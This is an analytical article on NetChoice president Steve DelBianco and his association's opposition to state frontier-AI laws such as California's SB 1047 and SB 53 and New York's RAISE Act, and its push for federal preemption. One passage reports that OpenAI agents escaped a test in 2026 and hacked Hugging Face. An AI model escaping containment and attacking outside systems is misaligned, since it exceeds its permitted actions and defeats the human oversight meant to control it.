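# Steve DelBianco and NetChoice's opposition to state frontier-AI regulation

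## Steve DelBianco, NetChoice and his own words on AI

Steve DelBianco is the president and chief executive of NetChoice, a trade association of online businesses in Washington, D.C. NetChoice lobbies, testifies and goes to court against laws, mostly from the states, that it sees as a threat to online commerce or speech. Since 2024 it has also opposed state bills on the most capable AI models, and it asks Congress to set one federal rule instead. DelBianco helped start NetChoice and sets its agenda with its members. But his staff, or coalitions that NetChoice joined, signed most of what it has published on AI, so the arguments in those documents may not all be his.

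### From IT consulting to lobbying

DelBianco worked in business before he moved into policy. He has degrees in engineering and economics from the University of Pennsylvania and an MBA from its Wharton School, and he founded Financial Dynamics, an IT consulting firm. Its revenue had passed $20 million by 1997, according to *Steve DelBianco*, a biography from the Family Online Safety Institute. He sold the firm to a national company that year, according to a profile also titled *Steve DelBianco*, from the technology think tank ITIF. He still invests in young companies as a partner in venture capital funds.

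He then helped start two lobbying groups, which the U.S. Department of Justice's *Biography* names as the Association for Competitive Technology (now ACT | The App Association) and NetChoice. The same page lists him as an investor and board member of eRealty.com, a startup brokerage that let home buyers search and communicate online.

Much of his work since has been on issues much older than the AI debate. NetChoice sued several states over laws that made out-of-state sellers collect sales tax. At ICANN, the body that coordinates the internet's domain names, business users elected him their policy chair for 15 years. NetChoice's *Steve DelBianco*, his official biography, lists 25 appearances before Congress and more than 100 before state legislatures. It also lists a seat on the Private Enterprise Board of the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which brings companies together with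 mostly conservative state legislators to draft model bills. The seat is relevant because the AI bills that NetChoice opposes begin in state legislatures.

Lions of Liberty's *Steve DelBianco*, a guest profile from a libertarian podcast on which he appeared in March 2022, describes him as having spent about three decades fighting government efforts to curb progress. It says technology keeps making life better and gives Uber, Expedia, Airbnb, PayPal and Amazon as examples, four of which are NetChoice members. According to the profile, he went into policy when he saw antitrust and other rules crush competition and "protect the status quo". Its main example, and the best guide to what he thinks regulation does, is the Justice Department's case against the National Association of Realtors, which had tried to hold back online brokers such as eRealty.

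That example fits the general lesson rather poorly, because the barrier came from a private association of incumbents and the federal government sided with the newcomers. The Justice Department sued over the Realtors' own rules, which let brokers keep their listings off the websites of online competitors. A wine case in which NetChoice joined a brief to the Supreme Court fits better, because the barrier was a state law. According to NetChoice's *About Us*, the Court struck down Michigan's ban on interstate shipments.

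The outlook behind these fights could be called innovation-first, meaning that a new technology deserves the benefit of the doubt and anyone who proposes a rule for it should expect to be asked whom the rule protects from competition.

### NetChoice's members, money and methods

NetChoice began work in March 2001 with the support of online businesses that faced barriers to e-commerce. Its stated mission is "to make the Internet safe for free enterprise and free expression". Its members in January 2026 included Airbnb, eBay, Netflix and JP Morgan Chase. Several members have a direct stake in frontier-AI law, including OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, which build large general-purpose models, and X, whose owner develops the Grok models. Waymo and Wing, the self-driving and drone-delivery companies owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, are also members, but Anthropic is not.

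Google's *Trade Associations and Membership Organizations*, its 2025 list of the groups that receive the most substantial contributions from its US policy team, includes NetChoice but not the amount it received. NetChoice is a nonprofit under section 501(c)(6) of the tax code, which covers business leagues, so it does not have to tell the public who pays it or how much. Its total revenue in 2024 was $22.6 million and its expenses were $21.5 million.

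The Intercept reported in April 2024 that NetChoice had given more than $800,000 to organizations that later filed court briefs supporting it, including $450,000 in 2022 to TechFreedom, a think tank. TechFreedom and NetChoice later signed the same letter opposing California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on frontier models. The payments do not prove that TechFreedom argued anything it did not already believe, but they are relevant to anyone judging a coalition letter by its number of signatories.

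NetChoice ordinarily testifies to legislatures, submits comments to federal agencies and asks governors to veto bills. When those efforts fail, it often sues. *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026) announced a suit on November 13, 2026, against a state law that requires warning messages on websites. By then NetChoice's litigation page listed 27 of its own cases, against 18 states and the city of Chicago. Its lawsuits have drawn more attention than any other part of its work. An October 2024 New York Times profile, *The Tech Lobbying Group Helping to Broaden the First Amendment's Reach*, credited them with derailing several state laws, six of them on child safety, and credited NetChoice's lobbying with helping to stall the Kids Online Safety Act in Congress.

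The usual criticism of NetChoice is that a few very large companies speak through an association with a more neutral name. The Times profile also implies this when it describes NetChoice as a powerful lobby "representing Google, Meta and other major tech firms". Politicians make the charge more bluntly. In May 2026 Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal, the sponsors of the Kids Online Safety Act, welcomed OpenAI's support for the bill. *Blackburn, Blumenthal Announce OpenAI Endorsement of Kids Online Safety Act*, published by Senator Blackburn's office, includes their remark that increasingly the bill's only opponents were "Mark Zuckerberg and his lobbyists".

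In testimony on a Connecticut AI bill in March 2026, NetChoice (2026) described its members as businesses of all sizes, and the roster does include small firms such as Swimply, which rents out private swimming pools. But a varied membership does not show who decides NetChoice's positions. The dispute over the Kids Online Safety Act provides a little more evidence. Dataconomy reported that Snap, X and OpenAI had endorsed the bill, so at least three companies on the January roster backed a measure that NetChoice was fighting. This suggests that NetChoice does not simply follow its members' wishes, but it is also what a critic would expect if Meta's wishes counted for more than Snap's.

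No such split is visible among the largest companies on state AI laws. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (August 2025) reported that OpenAI, Meta and Google were pressing the White House and Congress to stop states from regulating AI. NetChoice's position matches theirs. It is hard to tell from outside whether that position follows from the companies' money or from NetChoice's 25 years of opposing state internet laws, since either would lead it to the same position.

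### Frontier models, state laws and preemption

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Bills usually identify these models by the amount of computation used to train them and the cost of training. The worry is about rare but enormous damage, such as a model helping someone with a weapon that could kill many people. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, an analysis for legislators, describes the bill as an attempt to set guardrails against catastrophic risks that experts had raised. The bill placed duties on developers, the companies that build the models, and on the cloud computing providers they use for training.

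States took up AI regulation partly because Congress had not regulated AI. Marketplace's *The case for a comprehensive federal law to oversee AI* (2025) cites a Brennan Center for Justice count showing that Congress considered 158 bills mentioning artificial intelligence over two years but passed no comprehensive AI law. California went first on frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and then convened experts to develop a policy framework, according to California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). A second bill, SB 53, followed in 2025, and New York's legislature passed its own frontier-model bill, the RAISE Act, the same year.

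Preemption means that federal law displaces state law. The Constitution makes federal law supreme, so Congress can forbid states to regulate a subject, with or without setting a federal rule of its own. A draft House bill of June 2026 combines preemption with a federal rule. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, it would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, and for three years it would bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". That wording would presumably cover SB 53 and the RAISE Act. It might well leave alone a state law on deployers, the companies that use AI in a product or service, such as an employer that screens job applicants with it. A moratorium of the kind Congress debated in 2025 is broader, because it stops states from enforcing AI laws for a number of years.

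### What DelBianco has said about AI

DelBianco's recorded statements on AI come mostly from a few months between October 2025 and February 2026, and the fullest of them concern electricity.

On February 9, 2026, DelBianco sat on a panel about AI infrastructure at State of the Net, an annual internet policy conference in Washington, with Marsden Hanna of Google, Lindsey Baxter Griffith of the climate think tank Clean Tomorrow and Tanya Das of the startup Dataerai. Broadband Breakfast's *Panel* (2026) reports him as saying that data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, lower electricity prices in the communities that have them, contrary to the public complaint that their power use raises everyone's bills. He cited the companies' commitments to pay for grid improvements and power generation, and laws in some states that prevent data centers from driving up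 consumers' rates.

DelBianco's reasons do not show that prices would fall. If companies pay for the lines and power plants they need, and state law keeps the rest off household bills, households are no worse off. Lower prices would require something more, such as a large new customer taking on part of the fixed cost of a grid that others already pay for. Broadband Breakfast's account gives no figures from him on this. It does mention bills in Pennsylvania, Georgia and Congress to shield ratepayers from data center costs, so legislators there evidently did not consider the matter settled.

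He was also frank about the industry's tactics. He said both parties had made a rational conversation about data centers almost impossible, so the industry looked for local governments that would listen. "We end up turning to commissioners", he said, describing an offer of support for science and engineering education, an upgrade to the municipal water system, and a promise to cover the industry's own costs. The commissioners "take those commitments on board and vote for the zoning changes". This approach continues an older NetChoice campaign for state tax laws that suit large data centers. DelBianco does not object to state and local government as such, since he relied here on state ratepayer laws to reassure the public and on county officials to get data centers built.

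Later the same day, DelBianco interviewed Keith Sonderling, the deputy secretary of labor. NetChoice's *Fireside Chat with Deputy Secretary Keith Sonderling* lists its subject as Sonderling's efforts to help American workers embrace the benefits of AI. Because DelBianco was asking the questions, the session is better evidence of his interests than of his beliefs.

Two earlier appearances came closer to regulation. On October 31, 2025, the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market think tank, released an hour-long podcast of the writer Kevin D. Williamson talking with DelBianco. The summary in CEI's *How the World Works with Steve DelBianco* lists the rise of generative AI, risk aversion, entrepreneurship and regulation among the topics, but attributes no position on them to him. Three weeks later he joined a NetChoice panel at the COSM technology conference with Neil Chilson,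 the head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, and Mark Baisley, a Colorado state senator. NetChoice (2025) billed it as a discussion of the "growing clash between rapid AI innovation and government regulation". The wording fits the innovation-first view, although it comes from the association and is not a quotation from DelBianco.

That view may apply less well to frontier models. In real estate and wine, the barrier protected established sellers from small newcomers. Frontier-AI bills mostly put their duties on the largest developers, several of them NetChoice members, and are meant to protect potential victims of a disaster. A defender of the view can answer that compliance costs fall hardest on the next challenger, or that developers will hold back useful products for fear of liability. Those arguments concern where a bill sets its thresholds and how much it requires, and they need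 a different kind of evidence from the story of eRealty. DelBianco's published remarks on AI do not address them.

A search found no statement by DelBianco himself on SB 1047. NetChoice signed the coalition letter asking Newsom to veto the bill, which is reproduced in R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, but the signatories are organizations, not individuals. In a September 2025 filing, NetChoice (2025) listed SB 53 and the RAISE Act among the "most problematic" state AI laws, but this is also the association's position, and nothing in the filing is attributed to DelBianco by name.

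NetChoice has generally sent people other than DelBianco to speak on the substance of AI law. Carl Szabo, then a vice president, testified on AI to the House Oversight Committee in March 2024. In *Testimony of Carl Szabo*, Szabo (2024) urged lawmakers to fill "discrete gaps" in existing law before writing sweeping new rules, and cited the fake Joe Biden robocalls to New Hampshire voters as a case existing law could already handle. Bartlett Cleland, the general counsel, testified to a Wisconsin study committee that October, according to NetChoice's *Artificial Intelligence*. Patrick Hedger, the director of policy, is named on an October 2025 filing to the White House science office in which NetChoice (2025) warned of a 50-state "patchwork" of AI laws. Corbin Barthold, a litigation fellow, spoke for NetChoice at a September 2026 briefing on AI and the First Amendment held by the Congressional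 Internet Caucus Academy (2026).

The State of the Net program shows the same division of labor on a single day. *RECORDINGS* (MacFie, 2026) lists every session. Chilson was on a panel about who is liable when AI systems act. Another session was a conversation with Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53. DelBianco was on the program twice, in sessions on energy and jobs.

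## Letters to governors against frontier-AI bills

NetChoice has argued against frontier-AI bills most directly in letters asking governors to veto them. It joined seven other organizations in the first, on California's SB 1047 in 2024. Members of DelBianco's staff wrote the later letters, to the governors of New York, California and Illinois, in their own names.

### What SB 1047 required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. A company that fine-tuned (further trained) an existing covered model would have taken on a developer's duties only if that work used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the computing thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would have changed only with inflation.

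The bill's main provision would have required developers to take reasonable care, the standard courts apply in negligence cases, not to produce a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or "materially enabling" a critical harm. They also could not have released a model that posed such a risk. Before training a model, a developer would have had to protect it from theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol describing its tests, safeguards and conditions for a shutdown. The developer would have had to publish the protocol with sensitive parts removed. An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and the developer would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general.

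The bill's definition of critical harm covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little human oversight in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other comparably severe harms were included, but harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere was excluded.

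The maximum penalty was a percentage of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. For a model at the bottom of the range, with $100 million of computing, it was 10 percent, or $10 million, for a first violation and 30 percent, or $30 million, for any later one. These penalties applied only if the violation caused death, injury, or property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The Brookings commentary *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) describes the attorney general as able to sue only once a critical harm had happened or was imminent. The bill's text is somewhat broader, because any death or property damage from a violation could bring a penalty, and the clause on court orders does not require harm or an imminent threat.

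### The coalition letter and Newsom's veto

On August 28, 2024, the day the Assembly passed the bill, the technology industry group Chamber of Progress announced a coalition letter urging Governor Newsom to veto it (*Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill*, 2024). The group signed the letter with NetChoice, TechFreedom, the R Street Institute, Engine, Context Fund, the Bay Area Council and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group.

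The letter, which NetChoice (2024) also published, acknowledged that the bill's supporters had accepted amendments in good faith. It objected mainly that the bill still regulated "model development instead of misuse". It argued that lawmakers should hold bad actors directly responsible and said they were already advancing bills to do so. It called the harms SB 1047 addressed "entirely theoretical" and the damage to California's economy "all too real", but did not estimate that damage.

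The letter's most specific complaint was about which models the bill covered. The $100 million threshold was based on the average market price of cloud computing, which the coalition thought would be "difficult to impossible" to determine because large customers negotiate individual prices and discounts. The problem was real, but the coalition exaggerated its effect. The bill let developers make a reasonable assessment of the cost themselves, and the exact figure mattered only for models near the threshold. The bill clearly excluded a company spending $20 million on training and covered one spending $500 million on a sufficiently large model. Uncertain prices could have mattered more in setting penalties, where the bill did not defer to the developer's own figure, but the coalition did not raise this in the letter.

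The coalition also warned that California would follow Europe, where it blamed a series of restrictive policies for the technology sector's problems. It cited an EU official, Gerard de Graaf, as calling SB 1047 essential to aligning the state's AI policy with Europe's, and said, without specifying which, that some of the bill's requirements went beyond the EU's AI Act. It regretted that lawmakers had reduced CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster for researchers, to a feasibility study.

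Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. Google, Meta and OpenAI had opposed it, while Anthropic and Elon Musk had cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, shared the coalition's concern for innovation and wanted "severe consequences for bad actors". But he wrote that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. He added that a California-only approach might well be warranted, especially if Congress did nothing.

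Newsom's main objection was that the bill classified models by size and cost and ignored where people used them. He argued that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. That argument supports a different and possibly broader law, whereas the coalition had complained that the scope of a narrow law was unclear. The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, did not believe that Newsom found the bill insufficiently comprehensive, and attributed the veto to lobbying and political calculation. NetChoice got the result it wanted, but the veto message is weak evidence that its arguments were the reason for the veto.

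### The RAISE Act letter

NetChoice wrote to New York Governor Kathy Hochul on June 17, 2025, after the legislature passed the RAISE Act. The bill required large developers to have a safety plan and report serious incidents within 72 hours. It set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, the same amounts SB 1047 would have allowed for a model at its cost threshold.

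Hedger (2025), in *New York Senate Bill S6953B*, objected that the bill would add to a patchwork of state laws, compel speech, put liability on developers instead of malicious actors, make developers answer for vague and unpredictable misuses, and stifle American innovation through the resulting uncertainty. The first two objections are also part of NetChoice's wider campaigns in Washington and in court. Like the coalition, Hedger compared the bill with European regulation. In a NetChoice press release the next day, *Gov. Hochul Should VETO the RAISE Act*, he called the bill a "legal minefield".

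Hedger objected that phrases such as "unreasonable risk" and "reasonably foreseeable" were vague. Courts use this language all the time, and Brookings notes in discussing SB 1047 that reasonable care has centuries of precedent behind it. But a developer can't learn from precedents about doctors and drivers how much testing a new model needs. SB 1047 partly addressed this problem by listing what a court should consider, including how a developer's protocol compared with those for similarly powerful models. Hedger's objection was reasonable, though it could support a clearer bill as easily as a veto.

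### From SB 53 to the Illinois audit rule

California's SB 53, which followed much of the advice of Newsom's expert group, provided the model for a clearer bill. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but reserves its fullest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and publish a report with each new frontier model. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection points out that the bill does not specify what standards they must meet. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or destroy property worth over $1 billion. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

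Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill. Lawmakers weakened it by removing independent audits, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million and limiting some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. Senator Scott Wiener expanded the bill in July 2025 and, in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, presented it as an application of the experts' "trust, but verify" approach.

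NetChoice's position on SB 53 is less clear than its position on SB 1047. The Assembly committee's analysis of September 11, 2025, lists Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, two of the 2024 signatories, as opponents, but not NetChoice. In *One Big Beautiful Veto Request*, Lilly (2025) asked Newsom on September 29, on NetChoice's behalf, to veto five bills, two of them on AI: AB 1064, on chatbots for children, and SB 7, on AI at work. Lilly called these "more of the same" after SB 1047 and a kind of "AI doomerism". The letter does not mention SB 53, which Newsom signed that day (Office of the Governor of California, 2025).

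In a federal filing that same month, however, NetChoice listed SB 53 among the most problematic state AI laws. It apparently made no late effort to stop the bill in Sacramento, perhaps because the amendments had removed what it most disliked, or because it expected Newsom to sign it and focused elsewhere.

Hochul signed the RAISE Act that December only after the legislature agreed to change it. In her signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected to broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Her objection resembles Hedger's complaint about vagueness, but nothing in the memo shows that his letter influenced her, and she chose amendments over the veto he had requested.

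The amendments, which she signed in March 2026, brought the act close to SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that they adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, while California allows 15 days. New York also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement every two years. Tech:NYC (2025), another industry group, had welcomed the alignment in December as a step toward "reducing patchwork policy". The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Letitia James, announced an enforcement unit in November 2026.

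When Illinois passed a similar bill, SB 315, NetChoice made a narrower request. Bos (2026), in *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, urged Governor JB Pritzker to veto the bill, or to strike a single subsection if he saw merit in the rest. NetChoice objected mainly to a requirement for independent audits by 2028, because the auditing standards and certifying bodies the bill relied on did not exist.

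That objection is more practical than most in the earlier letters, and the state could test it by looking for qualified auditors before the deadline. A legal duty to hire auditors might also create the profession. Pritzker signed the bill in July 2026, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes its audit requirement for large frontier developers as the first of its kind. The requirement starts on January 1, 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

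### Who should answer for misuse

NetChoice argued in both its 2024 and 2025 letters that liability belongs to the person who misuses a model. To illustrate this, Hedger wrote that the law does not hold a carmaker liable when a driver speeds, or a software company liable when a criminal writes a fraudulent letter on its word processor.

Both statements are true, but they leave out cases where the maker was also at fault. Under American product-liability law, manufacturers generally must allow for misuse they can foresee. A carmaker is not liable for a driver's decision to speed, but it may be liable if a badly designed fuel tank explodes in the crash. Negligence also depends on whether a danger was foreseeable and whether the company took sensible precautions. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an early version of SB 1047 cites the state's general rule that people are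 responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care.

NetChoice's argument is stronger when someone deliberately uses a model to commit a crime. Courts are often reluctant to blame a manufacturer for what a criminal chose to do with its product, especially if the crime was hard to predict. Hedger's point that a general-purpose model has a nearly unlimited number of uses is also relevant, since nobody can test them all. But SB 1047 required only reasonable care against a short list of extreme harms, not the prevention of every misuse, and developers have foreseen that models could be used to help make biological weapons.

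The word processor is the weaker comparison because it gives a fraudster hardly anything that a pen would not. SB 1047 applied only if the model materially enabled the harm, and it excluded information that people could reasonably get elsewhere. Relying on the wrongdoer alone also presents a practical difficulty, because someone who kills hundreds of people will not be able to compensate the victims, and the threat of a lawsuit may not deter them.

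Brookings argues that tort law, which covers negligence and other civil wrongs, already requires AI developers to take reasonable care, so SB 1047 mostly clarified an existing duty. If that is right, NetChoice is objecting partly to ordinary tort law. It would also mean that the bill's duty of care added less than supporters might have hoped, and that most of the bill's value was in the audits, the published protocols and the attorney general's powers.

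The Brookings article lists four misrepresentations of SB 1047, only some of which appear in the letter that NetChoice signed. The clearest match is the claim that developers would have to guarantee safety. The coalition quoted eight members of Congress who thought it unreasonable to expect developers "to completely control" what users do, and difficult or impossible "to certify certain outcomes". Brookings replies that even an earlier draft, which required "reasonable assurance", expressly did not require full certainty, and that the final version required only reasonable care. The bill's text supports this reply, since the annual compliance statement that developers had to sign had to include an assessment of the risk that their precautions would not be enough.

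Brookings also corrects the claim that the bill covered startups and academics. This partly answers the coalition, which had complained that the bill's scope was uncertain but had not said that it covered small companies. The remaining two corrections address claims about perjury and a "kill switch" for shutting models down, neither of which appears in the coalition's letter. Brookings also quotes Wiener's remark that "Good faith mistakes are not perjury," but he was answering the startup accelerator Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

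The later laws mostly avoid the dispute. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act penalize a developer for failing in its own duties, such as publishing a plan, following it and reporting incidents, and NetChoice's argument about misuse has little force against such duties. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* notes that the report from Newsom's experts contained no serious discussion of legal liability, and that SB 53 turned to transparency instead.

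### Whether the harms are theoretical

The coalition wrote in 2024 that there were no real-world examples of third parties misusing foundation models (large general-purpose models) "to cause mass casualty events". This was a reasonable point about the past, but SB 1047 was meant to prevent such an event, so the lack of examples could not show that the bill was unnecessary. The letter also quoted only the weapons part of the bill's definition of critical harm and did not discuss costly cyberattacks or models acting with little human oversight.

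The letter also cited a ScienceDaily item on new academic research, quoting a sentence that said large language models "cannot learn independently or acquire new skills" and therefore pose no existential threat. That claim is about what models can become on their own. It does not answer the concern about misuse, because someone who wants help with a weapon needs only a model that already has the relevant knowledge from its training. The research is also evidence about the models of 2024, whereas the bill's findings refer to the dangers of future development.

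Developers have treated these risks as serious enough to plan for. In its letter supporting SB 53, which the Assembly committee reproduces, Anthropic said that the bill would formalize safety practices that it already followed and that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted in similar form. Such plans are hard to reconcile with the description "entirely theoretical", particularly when OpenAI is a NetChoice member, though they do not prove that a catastrophe is likely.

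In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The hack does not contradict the coalition's sentence, because it was neither misuse by a third party nor a mass-casualty event. But it resembles the danger the letter did not address, that of a model acting outside human control. California found that the hack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), and Wiener said that Newsom should have accepted the original bill.

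The difference between the two texts gives Wiener's reply some support. SB 53 generally requires a developer to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. SB 1047 would have required a report when a model acted on its own and this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could at least have asked whether the hack met that test, though the answer is debatable. After the hack, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, August 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

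## Submissions to Congress and federal agencies for one national rule

NetChoice mainly tells Congress and federal agencies that state AI laws form a patchwork, and that Congress should replace them with one national rule. It said so in a 2025 letter to the Senate, in filings with the Justice Department and the White House science office that September and October, and in comments to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in July 2026. Amy Bos, then NetChoice's director of state and federal affairs, signed the Justice Department filing, and Patrick Hedger signed the White House filing and the FTC comments.

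### The argument for preemption

NetChoice argues for one national rule because AI services cross state lines. A company can train a model once and offer it everywhere, so one state's rule may change what people in other states receive. In NetChoice's *Department of Justice Request for Information on State Laws* (2025), Bos called state AI regulation one of the most severe threats to interstate commerce in technology. She wrote that companies facing different state laws must either follow the strictest one nationwide, which often lets California regulate the entire internet, or build costly systems to track each user's location.

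NetChoice also objects to the cost of complying with many state laws. Each additional law requires more legal advice, records and tests, and a large company can spread that expense over more customers than a startup can. NetChoice told the Senate that a temporary pause on state rules would let small businesses concentrate on development instead of "navigating 50 different regulatory frameworks". It also argues that a patchwork of state laws helps China. In NetChoice's *Request for Information on Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Hedger wrote that a patchwork drains resources and "hands a significant advantage to our global rivals".

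Congress's clear power to regulate interstate commerce does not show that it should displace the states here. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) concluded from the history of earlier technologies that differing state laws are not usually enough to justify preemption. The industry must also form a truly national market, in which economies of scale outweigh the benefits of local choice. Frontier-model development seems to meet this test, since it would make no sense for a developer to train a separate model for each state. The use of AI in hiring or lending meets it less clearly, because employers and lenders already work under state law.

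### The state laws in the patchwork

Bos listed four state measures as the most problematic. Two were the frontier-model bills, SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The other two, Colorado's SB 24-205 and guidance from New Jersey, concern automated decisions, such as a tool's ranking of job applicants.

Colorado's act, passed in 2024, covers "high-risk" systems used in important decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and financial services, and aims to prevent discrimination. It required deployers to assess the systems' impact, run risk management programs and carry out an annual review, which they could do themselves. Developers had to take reasonable care and give deployers the documentation they needed. Bos incorrectly wrote that the act required developers to assess their systems' impact, run risk management programs and submit to annual third-party audits. Hedger's filing a month later quoted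 a law firm's summary that correctly placed the risk management duty on deployers.

Virginia's HB 2094 would have created similar duties. NetChoice urged Governor Glenn Youngkin to veto it, and he did in March 2025. NetChoice was at first friendlier to Texas. When Representative Giovanni Capriglione introduced an AI framework, NetChoice said it was "excited by" the attention of leaders like him, but it later testified against his bill HB 149. The version Texas enacted in 2025 forbids using AI with the intent to discriminate, and a discriminatory effect alone does not prove intent. This rule is much lighter than Colorado's, which required companies to look for discrimination before anyone complained.

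### Whether the laws conflict

Bos gave the example of a company that uses the same AI hiring tool in several states. It would face impact assessments in Colorado, bias audits in New York under the RAISE Act, and liability in New Jersey for discriminatory effects. The example is realistic except for the reference to the RAISE Act, which regulates frontier models, not hiring. Hedger had treated it as a frontier-model law in his letter to Governor Hochul three months earlier. Bos may have confused it with a New York City law that requires bias audits of automated hiring tools.

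Even then, the employer could obey all three rules by assessing the tool for Colorado, hiring an auditor for New York and checking the tool's results for New Jersey. Some of the work would serve more than one purpose. The extra expense would come from repetition, which states could reduce by accepting one another's assessments. New Jersey also added less than Bos implied, because its guidance explains how the state's existing discrimination law applies to automated tools. That law would presumably survive the federal moratorium Bos wanted, which would leave existing discrimination laws in place "no matter what technology is involved".

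The frontier-model laws differ even less now that New York has amended the RAISE Act to resemble SB 53. A developer that meets New York's shorter deadline for reporting incidents will also meet California's.

State laws would directly conflict if one state required what another forbade. Hedger came closer to describing such a conflict in the FTC comments. NetChoice (2026) warned that attorneys general with opposing political views might enforce subjective standards, so that "Compliance in one jurisdiction could easily trigger liability in another." Colorado's act, for example, excluded efforts to increase diversity from its definition of discrimination, and a state that disapproved of those efforts could penalize them. Such a conflict is plausible, but Hedger did not name a state that had penalized them. He asked the FTC to identify conflicting state mandates in a report to Congress. That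 report would be useful, but it is odd for NetChoice to request it after arguing for a year that the conflicts were severe.

NetChoice has also suggested a way to make state laws more alike without preemption. Colorado's act gave a legal defense to companies that followed a voluntary risk management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. In the October 2025 filing, Hedger proposed revising that framework to match the Trump administration's policy, so that state laws relying on it would change too. His supporting quotation included SB 1047 among the laws, though Newsom had vetoed it a year earlier. Still, the proposal would work for any state that ties its rules to the framework, and it shows that the states were not all inventing separate standards.

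### The cost to small companies

The best evidence Bos offered on small companies came from outside AI. Bluesky, a small social network, blocked users in Mississippi because it found the state's age-verification law too expensive and invasive to follow. This shows that a single state's law can drive away a small company, but it doesn't show the effect of conflicting laws, because Bluesky was responding to Mississippi's law alone.

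Hedger's main figures came from Europe, where startups reported that compliance made up 45 percent of their technology costs. Amazon Web Services, whose parent company is a NetChoice member, published the survey with the research firm Strand Partners. But the European Union's AI Act is a single law for all its member countries. If these companies were struggling with it, their experience is an argument against strict rules, including a strict federal law, but is little evidence of what complying with 50 sets of state rules would cost.

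Small companies also have less at stake in the frontier-model laws than in the laws on automated decisions. The revenue threshold in SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act exempts them from the most extensive duties. A startup that sells a hiring tool built on someone else's model could face duties like Colorado's long before its revenue approached that threshold.

### Whether state laws help China

Hedger wrote in October 2025 that China was "rapidly closing a relatively small gap" with the United States in AI capabilities, citing an analysis by Lennart Heim of the research organization RAND and a news report on research by the brokerage CLSA. He used these sources, neither of which was about state law, to argue for replacing the Biden administration's limits on exports of AI chips and models.

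Both sources also qualified the claim about China. Heim's title added that "America's Real Advantage Lies Elsewhere", and the news report's headline said that China remained behind in advanced chips.

If the gap between American and Chinese models is small, even a short delay from state law could matter. NetChoice has not estimated any such delay or offered other evidence that state laws affect the gap. The two assessments Hedger cited appeared before Newsom signed SB 53, California's frontier-model law, so that law had not helped China narrow the gap. Publishing a safety plan probably takes little time compared with training a model, especially for developers that already have one.

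The argument about competition with China also applies to federal rules. House Speaker Mike Johnson used it in September 2026 against any moratorium on AI development, warning that the country would "lose our edge to China", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). A strict national law could slow developers as much as a strict state one. The argument therefore supports light rules at either level, and does not by itself favor a national rule.

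### The 2025 moratorium

Republicans first tried to stop state AI laws through a budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill. The version the House passed on May 22, 2025, by 215 votes to 214, would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws that regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. It did not set federal rules in their place. NetChoice had praised the ban when the House Energy and Commerce Committee released the text.

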